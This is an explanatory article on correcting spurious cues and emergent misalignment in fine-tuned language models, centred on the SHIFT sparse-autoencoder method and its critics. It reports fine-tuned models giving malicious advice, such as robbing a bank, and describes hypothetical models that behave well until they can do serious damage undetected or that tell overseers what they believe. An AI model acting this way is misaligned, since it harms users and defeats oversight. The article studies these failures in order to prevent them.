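# Using interpretability to correct unintended generalization in fine-tuned models

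## The problem of unintended generalization and the tools for editing concepts

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a particular skill or manner. Those examples never cover every input the network will meet, so its behaviour on new inputs depends on which rule it learned from them. Unintended generalization occurs when more than one rule fits the examples and the network learns one the developer did not want. Interpretability, the study of the computation inside a trained network, suggests a way to correct this by finding the unwanted concept among the network's internal quantities and removing or counteracting it there. Simpler remedies change the data, the prompt or the training objective without directly editing the network's internal quantities.

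### Two rules that fit the same data

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They started with Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies in which the task is to name the person's profession, and kept only male professors (label 0) and female nurses (label 1). In what they call the ambiguous set, "Is this person a nurse?" and "Is this person a woman?" have the same answer for every biography. Gender is here a spurious cue, a property that predicts the training labels but that the developer does not want the model to use.

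Training loss cannot separate the two rules. For biographies $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss of a classifier $f$ is

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. The predictions on the training biographies are the only thing about $f$ that enters. A profession classifier and a gender classifier make the same predictions there, so they have the same loss, whatever $\ell$ is. Collecting ten thousand more male professors and female nurses changes nothing, and neither does holding some of them back as a validation set.

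Which rule a model learns depends mostly on which is easiest to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study this using strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, but the third entry offers a shortcut because it equals the label in all but a small fraction of examples. Reading one entry is easier than comparing two. They prove that a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If the fraction of exceptions shrinks quickly enough as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 1 where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 where it disagrees. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. When the fraction of exceptions stays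 constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives the usual explanation of why a network keeps relying on a cue it learned early. Once the network can use the cue to fit most examples confidently, the loss on them flattens out and little gradient remains to push the network towards the intended features. It can then learn those features mainly from examples where the cue fails, and the professor–nurse set has no such examples.

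A classifier trained on the ambiguous set mostly follows the gender rule. Samuel Marks (2024), in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, reports on one built from Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, its predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62% of the time. The gender and profession rules agree on half of this set. These figures therefore imply that the classifier was right about 99% of the time where the rules agree, and followed profession only about 25% of the time where they disagree. Other work has since adopted the pair of datasets as a test, including *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it on three language models.

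### Emergent misalignment

In models that write free text, unintended generalization can take the form of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes, and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from wrong advice in eight other domains, including health, law and personal finance. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Wang and colleagues define misalignment fairly strictly, as malicious intent to harm or control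 humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a model that merely expresses a wish for more power doesn't count.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so something about the implied intent matters, not only the code. The rates also depend heavily on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48.

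This training set also fits two rules, "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people". *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites Soligo and colleagues' explanation that models learn the general rule because general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is the more stable solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen model (from Alibaba's open family) on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, to see whether any run could reach an equally low training loss with better behaviour elsewhere. None did by a meaningful margin, and across most of their model–dataset combinations, lower training loss went with more misalignment. The schedule experiment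 covered only one model, one dataset and a handful of schedules, so it can't rule out a better solution, but it suggests that ordinary adjustments to training don't find one.

Unlike the narrow rule in the biographies, the one here is itself harmful. Researchers treat it as a stand-in for whatever a developer legitimately wants to teach. They measure in-domain performance (how well the model learns the narrow task) alongside misalignment, because a model that learned nothing would pass any test of misalignment.

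### Disambiguating data, and the lack of them

The usual remedy for a spurious cue is disambiguating data, meaning labelled examples on which the intended rule and the cue give different answers. For example, if a classifier uses gender to tell nurses from professors, adding male nurses and female professors to the training data raises its loss, because the gender rule gets them wrong. Many methods are variations on this that collect such examples, give extra weight to the few that exist, or directly optimize worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst.

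These methods work best when somebody has already labelled the cue. Without such labels, Li and colleagues could only rebalance their training data by class. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and blond men are rare, rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%. On Waterbirds, another image benchmark, it did not help, and worst-group accuracy went from 32.2% to 31.6%.

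Marks and colleagues observe that nearly all earlier work on the problem needs disambiguating data, which the structure of some tasks rules out. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, gives a hospital example in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Suppose every x-ray showing pneumonia comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B. A classifier trained on these x-rays learns to tell the hospitals apart, and collecting data that separates the two cues might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. The worry has a real source in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well such networks carry over from one hospital system to another. Marks's example is the extreme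 case, in which the hospital predicts the diagnosis in 100% of the training data.

Marks also considers more speculative cases. A model might behave well until it is certain that it has a chance to do serious damage, and no test a developer can stage would be convincing enough to trigger the harmful behavior. Or a model might report what its overseers believe instead of what it has worked out for itself. Inputs where these two policies give different answers may be easy to find, but the overseers can't label them because they can't tell which answer is right.

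*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is very good at turning data and judgments about outputs into models that behave accordingly. Interpretability is therefore unlikely to beat the best ordinary method when a fault is easy to elicit and detect in a model's outputs. It has a chance when something prevents developers from getting the data or judging the outputs. They could then still check whether the model computes its answer from the intended features, and so is "right for the right reasons". Marks adds that, outside research, developers should usually try harder to get better data first.

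A commenter on *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* objected that the professor–nurse demonstration may have indirectly used disambiguating data. The researchers interpreted the network's features by looking at general web text, which includes male nurses. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, since some features are active only on female pronouns and their meaning is obvious. That is plausible for gender, but Marks concedes that the method would probably fail on a harder case, a network with one feature for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans". Telling those features apart looks about as hard as the original problem.

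Emergent misalignment fits this scheme poorly because it is easy to see in outputs and takes little data to correct. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Marks still lists it as a worthwhile problem, provided that researchers leave the training data unmodified. Researchers choose that restriction for insecure code, whereas circumstances force it on them in the x-ray case, so success on insecure code is evidence that a technique works but much weaker evidence that anyone needs it.

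Finding an unknown cue is also a different task from removing a known one. When the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, a developer can suspect gender just by reading the biographies. But the developer still has no labelled male nurses to train on, and has to find another way to remove the classifier's dependence on gender. SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues introduced with this dataset, removed most of that dependence under the same restriction. The claim that interpretability is also good at discovering cues nobody suspected needs separate evidence.

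### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The list at a given point is called an activation. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the residual stream, the model's main channel, as a shared memory to which each layer adds its output without overwriting what is already there. Because the layers' outputs are added together, one can treat an activation as a vector $h$ and measure how much of it points in a given direction. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nadaf studies, $h$ has 5,120 entries. A direction is a vector $v$ in this space along which the model represents a concept. If $v$ has length 1, the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how much of the concept is present.

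The simplest way to get a direction is a difference in means. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. They averaged the activations over the words of each answer to get $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$, and computed

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad N = 50.$$

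The second step scales the result to length 1. As they point out, the direction may also pick up differences in content or style between misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf tries to remove those differences by generating each response once and having the model read it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The response is identical both times, so only the framing can differ. Even then, the resulting set of directions overlapped somewhat with a set built for style (0.18 on a scale where identical sets score 1).

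A difference in means requires examples that isolate the concept, which is a problem when the model generalized wrongly because its training data lacked such examples. If all the professors in the data are men and all the nurses are women, subtracting the mean activation for nurses from the mean for professors gives a direction that mixes gender with profession. The training loss couldn't separate the two either, because they always vary together in the data. Isolating the concept therefore requires contrasting text from another source or a method that doesn't need contrasting examples.

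Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are such a method. Individual neurons are hard to read because a network packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons, a condition known as superposition. An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Marks and colleagues,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most $i$. The vector $b$ is the same for all inputs, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE feature is a direction together with its strength. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, with a penalty on the total strength that keeps the number of active features small. Training uses no labels, so a person decides afterwards what a feature stands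 for by reading the texts on which it is most active. For Pythia-70M, the SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had entries, but the error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Editing the features cannot change anything represented in the error term.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + a\,v.$$

A positive $a$ strengthens the concept and a negative $a$ weakens it. Wang and colleagues used steering to find the SAE features in GPT-4o that most strongly controlled misalignment. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered with each, and narrowed them to ten. Too large an $a$ produces gibberish, so they capped the steering at the point where 10% of answers became incoherent.

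Ablation takes the concept out. For a direction $v$ of length 1, one can project it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so $h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of $h'$ and $v$ is $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$, so nothing along $v$ remains. Steering with $a = -2$ would give the same result here, but steering subtracts the same amount from every activation, so an activation with less of the concept would end up with a negative component along $v$.

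The example also shows how removing one concept can weaken another. Suppose that $v$ stands for gender and that the model represents profession along $(1, 0)$. Because the two directions overlap, removing gender also reduces the profession reading from 2 to 0.8.

With an SAE, one can instead set a single strength $f_i(x)$ to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and leave the other terms unchanged. This is gentler than projection because it keeps any components of the other features and the error term that lie along $v_i$.

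### Edits after training and edits during it

The same operations have different effects depending on when they are applied. After training, the model has already learned the unwanted rule, so subtracting a direction each time it runs suppresses the rule's effects. Kaczér and colleagues exclude such edits from their comparison because, they argue, training still produces a broadly misaligned model.

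An edit during training changes what the model learns. One option is to project the unwanted direction out of the activations at every training step, so that the update cannot use it. Preventative steering instead adds the direction during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to move that way, and stops adding it at deployment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) changes the loss rather than the activations, adding a term that penalizes chosen SAE features for moving in the misaligned direction relative to the original model.

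Nadaf tried editing one model both during and after fine-tuning. Projecting out a small set of "persona" directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Without this random-direction control, it would be hard to know whether the chosen concept mattered or whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Three edits to the weights after training left the misaligned disposition in place. However, the successful intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

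### What counts as a simpler remedy

Any claim for these tools needs a comparison with methods that don't use them. For Marks, interpretability means "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation", and by that standard the baselines fall into a few groups. A developer can change the data, for instance by mixing in ordinary helpful examples, or change the training prompt, as inoculation prompting does by openly asking for the unwanted trait. Stopping the training early is another option. So is adding a term to the loss that looks only at outputs, and the common choice there is a KL penalty, which punishes the model's output probabilities for moving away from those of the original:

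$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Kaczér and colleagues also test a penalty on the distance between the new model's activations and the old model's. Nobody has to know what any activation means to use this penalty, so it is a baseline under Marks's definition. A steering direction computed from examples of good and bad behaviour is harder to classify. A person chose and named the concept, yet Marks regards steering with such directions as a central case of controlling behaviour with demonstration data, where ordinary training will probably do better.

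## SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

SHIFT, or Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, is a method for correcting a classifier that has learned a spurious cue when no available data separate that cue from the correct label. A person inspects the SAE features that drive the classifier's answers and removes those irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues tested it on the professor–nurse biographies, where it brought the classifier close to the accuracy of one that had also trained on male nurses and female professors. In 2025 a critic found that deleting words such as "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies works about as well, and Samuel Marks agreed.

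### The classifier and the four steps

Marks and colleagues averaged Pythia-70M's layer 4 activations over each biography, then trained a linear probe on the averages to predict whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Layer 4 is the second-to-last of the model's six layers, which are numbered from 0. The researchers chose it for its accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies, which included no male nurses or female professors.

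Training did not change Pythia-70M's weights. It only determined which of the model's existing representations the probe would use, so this is fine-tuning in a narrow sense.

SHIFT then proceeds in four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
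3. Ablate the irrelevant features, by setting their strengths to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with the ablations in place.

Ablation can also damage something the classifier needs for the intended task, so the last step is to retrain the probe, which lets it make better use of what remains.

The first step has to search about 524,000 features, spread across 16 SAEs with 32,768 features each. Marks and colleagues used one SAE for the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens before the first layer processes them. They used three more for each of layers 0 through 4: one for the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, one for the output of the MLP, which works on each token separately, and one for the residual stream. That is too many features for a person to read, so SHIFT is practical only if the first step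 leaves a short list.

### Scoring features by their indirect effect

Marks and colleagues score a feature by its indirect effect, which is how much some measure of the output changes when one changes that feature and lets the rest of the network respond. Let $m$ be the measure and $a$ the strength of the feature. Given an input $x_{\text{clean}}$ and a second input $x_{\text{patch}}$ to compare it with,

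$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the feature's strength on the second input, and "do" means setting the feature to that value while the network processes the first. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If giving a feature its plural value sharply increases $m$ while the input is still "The teacher", that feature helps the model choose between singular and plural verbs.

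The biographies do not come in matched pairs like this. One could build pairs by swapping the pronouns, but only after guessing that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues instead measure the effect of setting each feature to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x),$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and only 0.6 once the feature is gone. Then $m$ rises from 0.11 to 0.51, and the indirect effect is about 0.41. A large positive value means that the classifier was relying on the feature.

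Gender features and profession features both score highly on the ambiguous biographies, because both help predict the label. The score therefore shows which features the classifier uses but not whether it should use them, so a person makes that judgment in the second step.

Measuring these effects exactly would take a separate run of the network for every feature on every biography. A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, treats $m$ as a straight line in $a$ and multiplies its slope by the size of the change:

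$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \, (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

With zero as the new value, this is just $-a \, \partial m / \partial a$. The slopes are cheap to get. If $h$ is the activation that the SAE decomposes and $v_i$ the direction of feature $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \nabla_h m \cdot v_i.$$

A single backward pass gives $\nabla_h m$ at every point in the network, so for a pair of inputs, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all the features.

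The linear estimate can be badly wrong when the classifier is already confident. Suppose the answer depends only on one feature's activation $a$, the probability of the correct label is $1/(1 + e^{-a})$, and $a = 4$. The classifier is then 98% sure, and a small change in $a$ hardly matters, but setting $a$ to zero would lower the probability to 50%. The true indirect effect is 0.67, while the slope at $a = 4$ gives an estimate of only 0.07.

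Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the old value and the new one:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N} \left( \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \right) (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the example just given, the estimate is 0.77, a little too high but far better than 0.07. This estimate takes more computation. One can't process two features together if the first feeds into the second, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the network as well as with $N$.

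Compared with exact effects, the simple slope was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so "Sparse Feature Circuits" uses it throughout.

Marks and colleagues also checked whether the scores identify the parts of the network that matter, using a task where the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. They kept the highest-scoring features and SAE error terms and set everything else to its average value. About 100 of these components preserved most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 individual neurons to preserve half of it. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because each error term is a whole vector but counts as one component. They also left out the earliest third of the network, where components tend to respond to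 specific words that the test sentences may not contain.

For the biographies, they added up each feature's effect over all the tokens in a biography, averaged these sums across biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above a threshold.

### Judging the features

For each of the 67 features, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages of general web text on which it was most active, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They ablated one feature in layer 3 because it was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature in layer 2 that was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), since it plausibly helps identify the profession.

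They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. Only a few features had to do with work, including one for passages about science and academia.

The judging was feasible because the features were unusually easy to interpret. In a separate exercise, machine learning researchers with an interest in AI alignment rated the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The top 30 features from the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features and 36.0 for the neurons with the largest effects on the same task. Other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

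Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT with neurons instead of SAE features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token containing capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether this neuron was more related to gender or to profession.

### Results on Pythia-70M

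The table shows Marks and colleagues' results on the balanced set, where gender and profession are unrelated. "Profession" and "Gender" are the percentages of predictions that match each label. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on gender, since half of each profession is female.

| Method | Uses labels from the balanced set | Profession (higher is better) | Gender (ideally 50) | Worst group (higher is better) |
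|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | No | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | Yes | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | Yes | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | Yes | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with correct profession labels. SHIFT with retraining matches its overall accuracy and comes within three points of its worst-group accuracy, without using any of those labels.

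The profession and gender columns together imply that accuracy on male nurses and female professors rose from about 25% to 84.5% after ablation and 91.1% after retraining. On male professors and female nurses, it fell from about 99% to 92.5% after ablation, then recovered to 95.1% after retraining. Some loss on this second group is expected, because gender had helped the original classifier label these biographies correctly.

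After retraining, the probe's agreement with gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%. Retraining could easily have undone the correction, because it used the same ambiguous labels, and any gender information that the probe could use after the ablation would still have helped to fit them. Someone might still be able to recover gender from the edited activations, but the retrained classifier made little use of it.

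The final version of the paper adds a control in which Marks and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen SAE features. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 61.8% on profession and 87.5% on gender. This is a weak control if they drew from all the features, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text. Ablating 55 features chosen at random from the 67 would have better tested whether the human judgments mattered.

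### Concept bottleneck probing and the skylines

Concept bottleneck probing also does without disambiguating data, and it needs no SAEs. It lets the classifier see only how closely a biography relates to a list of concepts that a person has chosen. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical images. They picked 20 keywords connected with the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". For each keyword they took Pythia-70M's layer 4 activation and subtracted the average over all 20, since the raw vectors were nearly parallel, to get a concept vector $c_i$. They then described each biography, with averaged activation $h$, by 20 numbers,

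$$z_i = \frac{h \cdot c_i}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 20,$$

and trained a linear classifier on those numbers alone, using the ambiguous biographies.

This raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 83.3%, though predictions still matched gender 60.1% of the time. One likely reason is that similarity scores can carry information about gender. If the model's representation of "nurse" overlaps with its representation of women, a woman's biography will score closer to "nurse" whatever her job. SHIFT did better. The fairest comparison is with its retrained version, since concept bottleneck probing also trains a new classifier on the edited representation. Retrained SHIFT scored about ten points higher on profession and 21 points higher on the worst group. Even so, concept bottleneck probing closed most of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle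 using a list of 20 words.

The two skylines measure how well ablation works when the features or neurons to ablate are chosen using labels that SHIFT does not have. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues ablated the 55 of the 67 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. SHIFT matched this skyline on profession accuracy and beat it on worst-group accuracy, 76.0% to 62.9%. They conclude that their judgments about which features to remove were close to optimal. The matching profession accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any two selections of 55 features from 67 share at least 43. The skyline also can't be a true upper limit, since SHIFT beat it on the worst group, and a feature that contributes a lot to predicting gender can still be useful for predicting profession.

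The neuron skyline did the same with 55 neurons, setting them to their average values. It reached only 75.5% accuracy on profession, and its predictions still matched gender 73.2% of the time. The neurons that contributed most to predicting gender also helped to predict profession, so removing them made both predictions worse. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that SAEs are useful, because removing individual neurons did not separate the two concepts nearly as well, even with labels to guide the selection.

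### The same experiment on Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, using SAEs Google had already released. This time they judged 43 of the 46 features on the list irrelevant. Ablating those 43 raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, with 50.0% on the worst group, so removing the gender features did much more damage than in Pythia. Retraining repaired the damage, raising profession accuracy to 95.0% and worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 95.0% and 93.1% for the oracle. Agreement with gender stayed near 52%.

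Concept bottleneck probing was more competitive here. It reached 90.2% accuracy on profession and 86.7% on the worst group, well ahead of SHIFT without retraining and roughly five points behind SHIFT with retraining. The neuron skyline performed worse than the original classifier, with 5.6% accuracy on the worst group.

Many layers of Gemma did equally well on the ambiguous data, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the original classifier generalized worst. They report choosing it to leave the most room for improvement, so the Gemma result starts from a deliberately bad case. In other experiments with Gemma, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers trained on biased biographies relied mainly on profession, and that how much they used gender depended on settings such as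 the batch size.

Some features were active mostly on the marker at the start of a text. These could have large effects on Gemma's output, but nobody could interpret them, so Marks and colleagues excluded them from the analysis and left them in place. A developer who follows the method can only remove features that a person can interpret.

### Embedding features and word deletion

The 2025 criticism starts from the 10 features, of the 55 ablated in Pythia-70M, that came from the SAE on the embeddings. The network has not yet moved any information between tokens at the embeddings, so "she" has the same vector in every biography, and an embedding feature can respond to the word but not to its context. Setting such a feature to zero is therefore much like deleting part of the word's meaning wherever it appears.

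The critic ablated only these 10 features, which do little more than recognize individual words, and got 85.6% on profession and 72.3% on the worst group. That is not far below the 88.5% and 76.0% that Marks and colleagues got by ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45, which come from the rest of the network, did worse, with 84% and 58.5%.

Karvonen and colleagues, including Samuel Marks, had already published nearly the same comparison: starting from 59%, they reached 86% from the embeddings alone, 84% from the layers alone and 88% from both. They also reached 90% with a single SAE applied to the residual stream at layer 4. It was a TopK SAE, a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. So one can remove gender late in the network, after the model has mixed information from many tokens. It is hard to tell from these figures whether such an ablation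 removes anything beyond the trace of the gendered words.

If SHIFT mostly removes words, a developer could delete those words from the text instead. The critic removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a probe on the edited ambiguous set, using the same training labels as SHIFT and no SAEs. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly above the 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

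The accuracy of deletion depends considerably on the layer. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deletion gave 86.5%, more than six points below SHIFT with retraining. A developer with only ambiguous data would need a reason to pick layer 1 other than its score on the balanced set, since using that score would amount to using disambiguating data. But a developer who deletes words need not use layer 4 either. Marks and colleagues chose that layer by its accuracy on biographies that still contained the gendered words, and the same rule might well select a different layer once those words are gone. Deletion can therefore match SHIFT on this task, but a developer with only ambiguous data could not rely on it to reach 93.7%.

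The critic also showed that the task requires only a small part of a language model. Using a different model, they averaged the embeddings of all the words in a biography, without running any of the layers, and trained a probe on the result. With the gendered words deleted, this probe reached 92.7% on the balanced set, compared with 89% in that run for a probe trained on the balanced set itself. Averaging embeddings discards word order and context, so telling nurses from professors is close to counting words.

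*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset of 397,340 biographies across 28 occupations and also tested "scrubbing", or deleting gendered words. The researchers removed each person's first name and 11 words, including "he", "she" and "Mrs". Their occupation classifiers stayed about as accurate, and the differences in accuracy between men and women shrank, but for some occupations they remained large. On scrubbed biographies balanced by occupation and gender, a classifier could still guess gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, using words such as "husband", "mother" and "women". De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

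The 2022 paper *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* reports a similar figure. After scrubbing, a probe could identify gender from a model's internal representation with 68.8% accuracy, down from 90.7%. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each profession worked better than scrubbing, but that isn't possible when all the nurses are women.

These leftover cues did not matter much in the critic's experiment. Nurses and professors write about such different things that a probe can fit the labels from words like "hospital" and "research", without relying much on the faint signal in "husband". Deletion should work less well when the two occupations are more alike, or when many ordinary words each carry a little of the cue.

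### Marks's reply

Samuel Marks accepted the central criticism that, given the same access SHIFT had, simpler methods can match its performance on this task. He distinguished between testing whether a method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler baselines. SHIFT could have failed the first test if ablation had left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the same rule, but that did not happen. Marks agreed that the critic had refuted the claim that SHIFT beats simpler baselines, and added that people often underrate the importance of this second test.

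Marks also considered the argument that word deletion just happens to work on these biographies, while SHIFT should also work in cases where deletion fails. He thought this might be right but called the reasoning "a bit shaky". SHIFT may have succeeded only because ablating the gender features effectively deleted the gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails.

There is some evidence against that possibility, though Marks called this evidence very weak. SHIFT still improved the Pythia classifier a good deal without any embedding features. On Gemma, Marks and colleagues used none, because the available embedding SAE was small and experimental. But a feature in a later layer can also detect the word "she", and many of the features they ablated did. So SHIFT's success without embedding features doesn't show that it works on concepts that no list of words would capture.

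Marks thought SHIFT had one smaller advantage, since reading through the features that drive a classifier could expose a cue nobody had noticed. To delete gendered words, a developer must already know that gender is the problem. The biography experiment did not test whether SHIFT can expose an unnoticed cue, because the people judging the features had chosen the cue themselves. Concept bottleneck probing also works without knowledge of the cue, since its keywords describe only the intended task, but it would not identify the cue.

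Marks proposed comparing SHIFT with simple word deletion on a harder task, to find out whether SHIFT does more than delete words. The suggested data were the Amazon product reviews that Karvonen and colleagues had used when they turned SHIFT into an automated test, an approach *SAEBench* (2025) later adopted. In those reviews, the type of product is correlated with whether the review is positive or negative. Reviewers can express displeasure in many ways, and a short list of words to delete would miss most of them.

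## Larger tests of SHIFT and the reliability of sparse autoencoder features

The Amazon reviews that Marks suggested as a harder test come from an earlier project by Karvonen and colleagues, who in 2024 wanted a way to tell good SAEs from bad ones. They reasoned that a better SAE should allow cleaner removal of a spurious cue, and turned SHIFT into an automatic score of SAE quality. They compared SAEs with one another, so their results don't settle whether SHIFT can do more than delete words.

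### An automatic version of SHIFT

The score starts from a linear probe trained on biased data, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses. Let $a$ be the probe's accuracy on the intended label over a balanced set, $a'$ its accuracy after the ablation, and $a^{*}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. The score is the share of the gap between $a$ and $a^{*}$ that the ablation closes:

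$$S = \frac{a' - a}{a^{*} - a}.$$

A score of 0 means the ablation did not help, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. The original result on Pythia-70M, before retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The automatic version has no retraining step, so any damage to the intended concept lowers the SAE's score.

Karvonen and colleagues use a single SAE at the layer the probe reads, which makes a feature's effect easy to calculate:

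$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}}).$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the probe's weight vector, and the second bracket is the difference in the feature's average strength between texts with and without the concept. They take the features with the largest effects, usually 50 on Gemma-2-2B.

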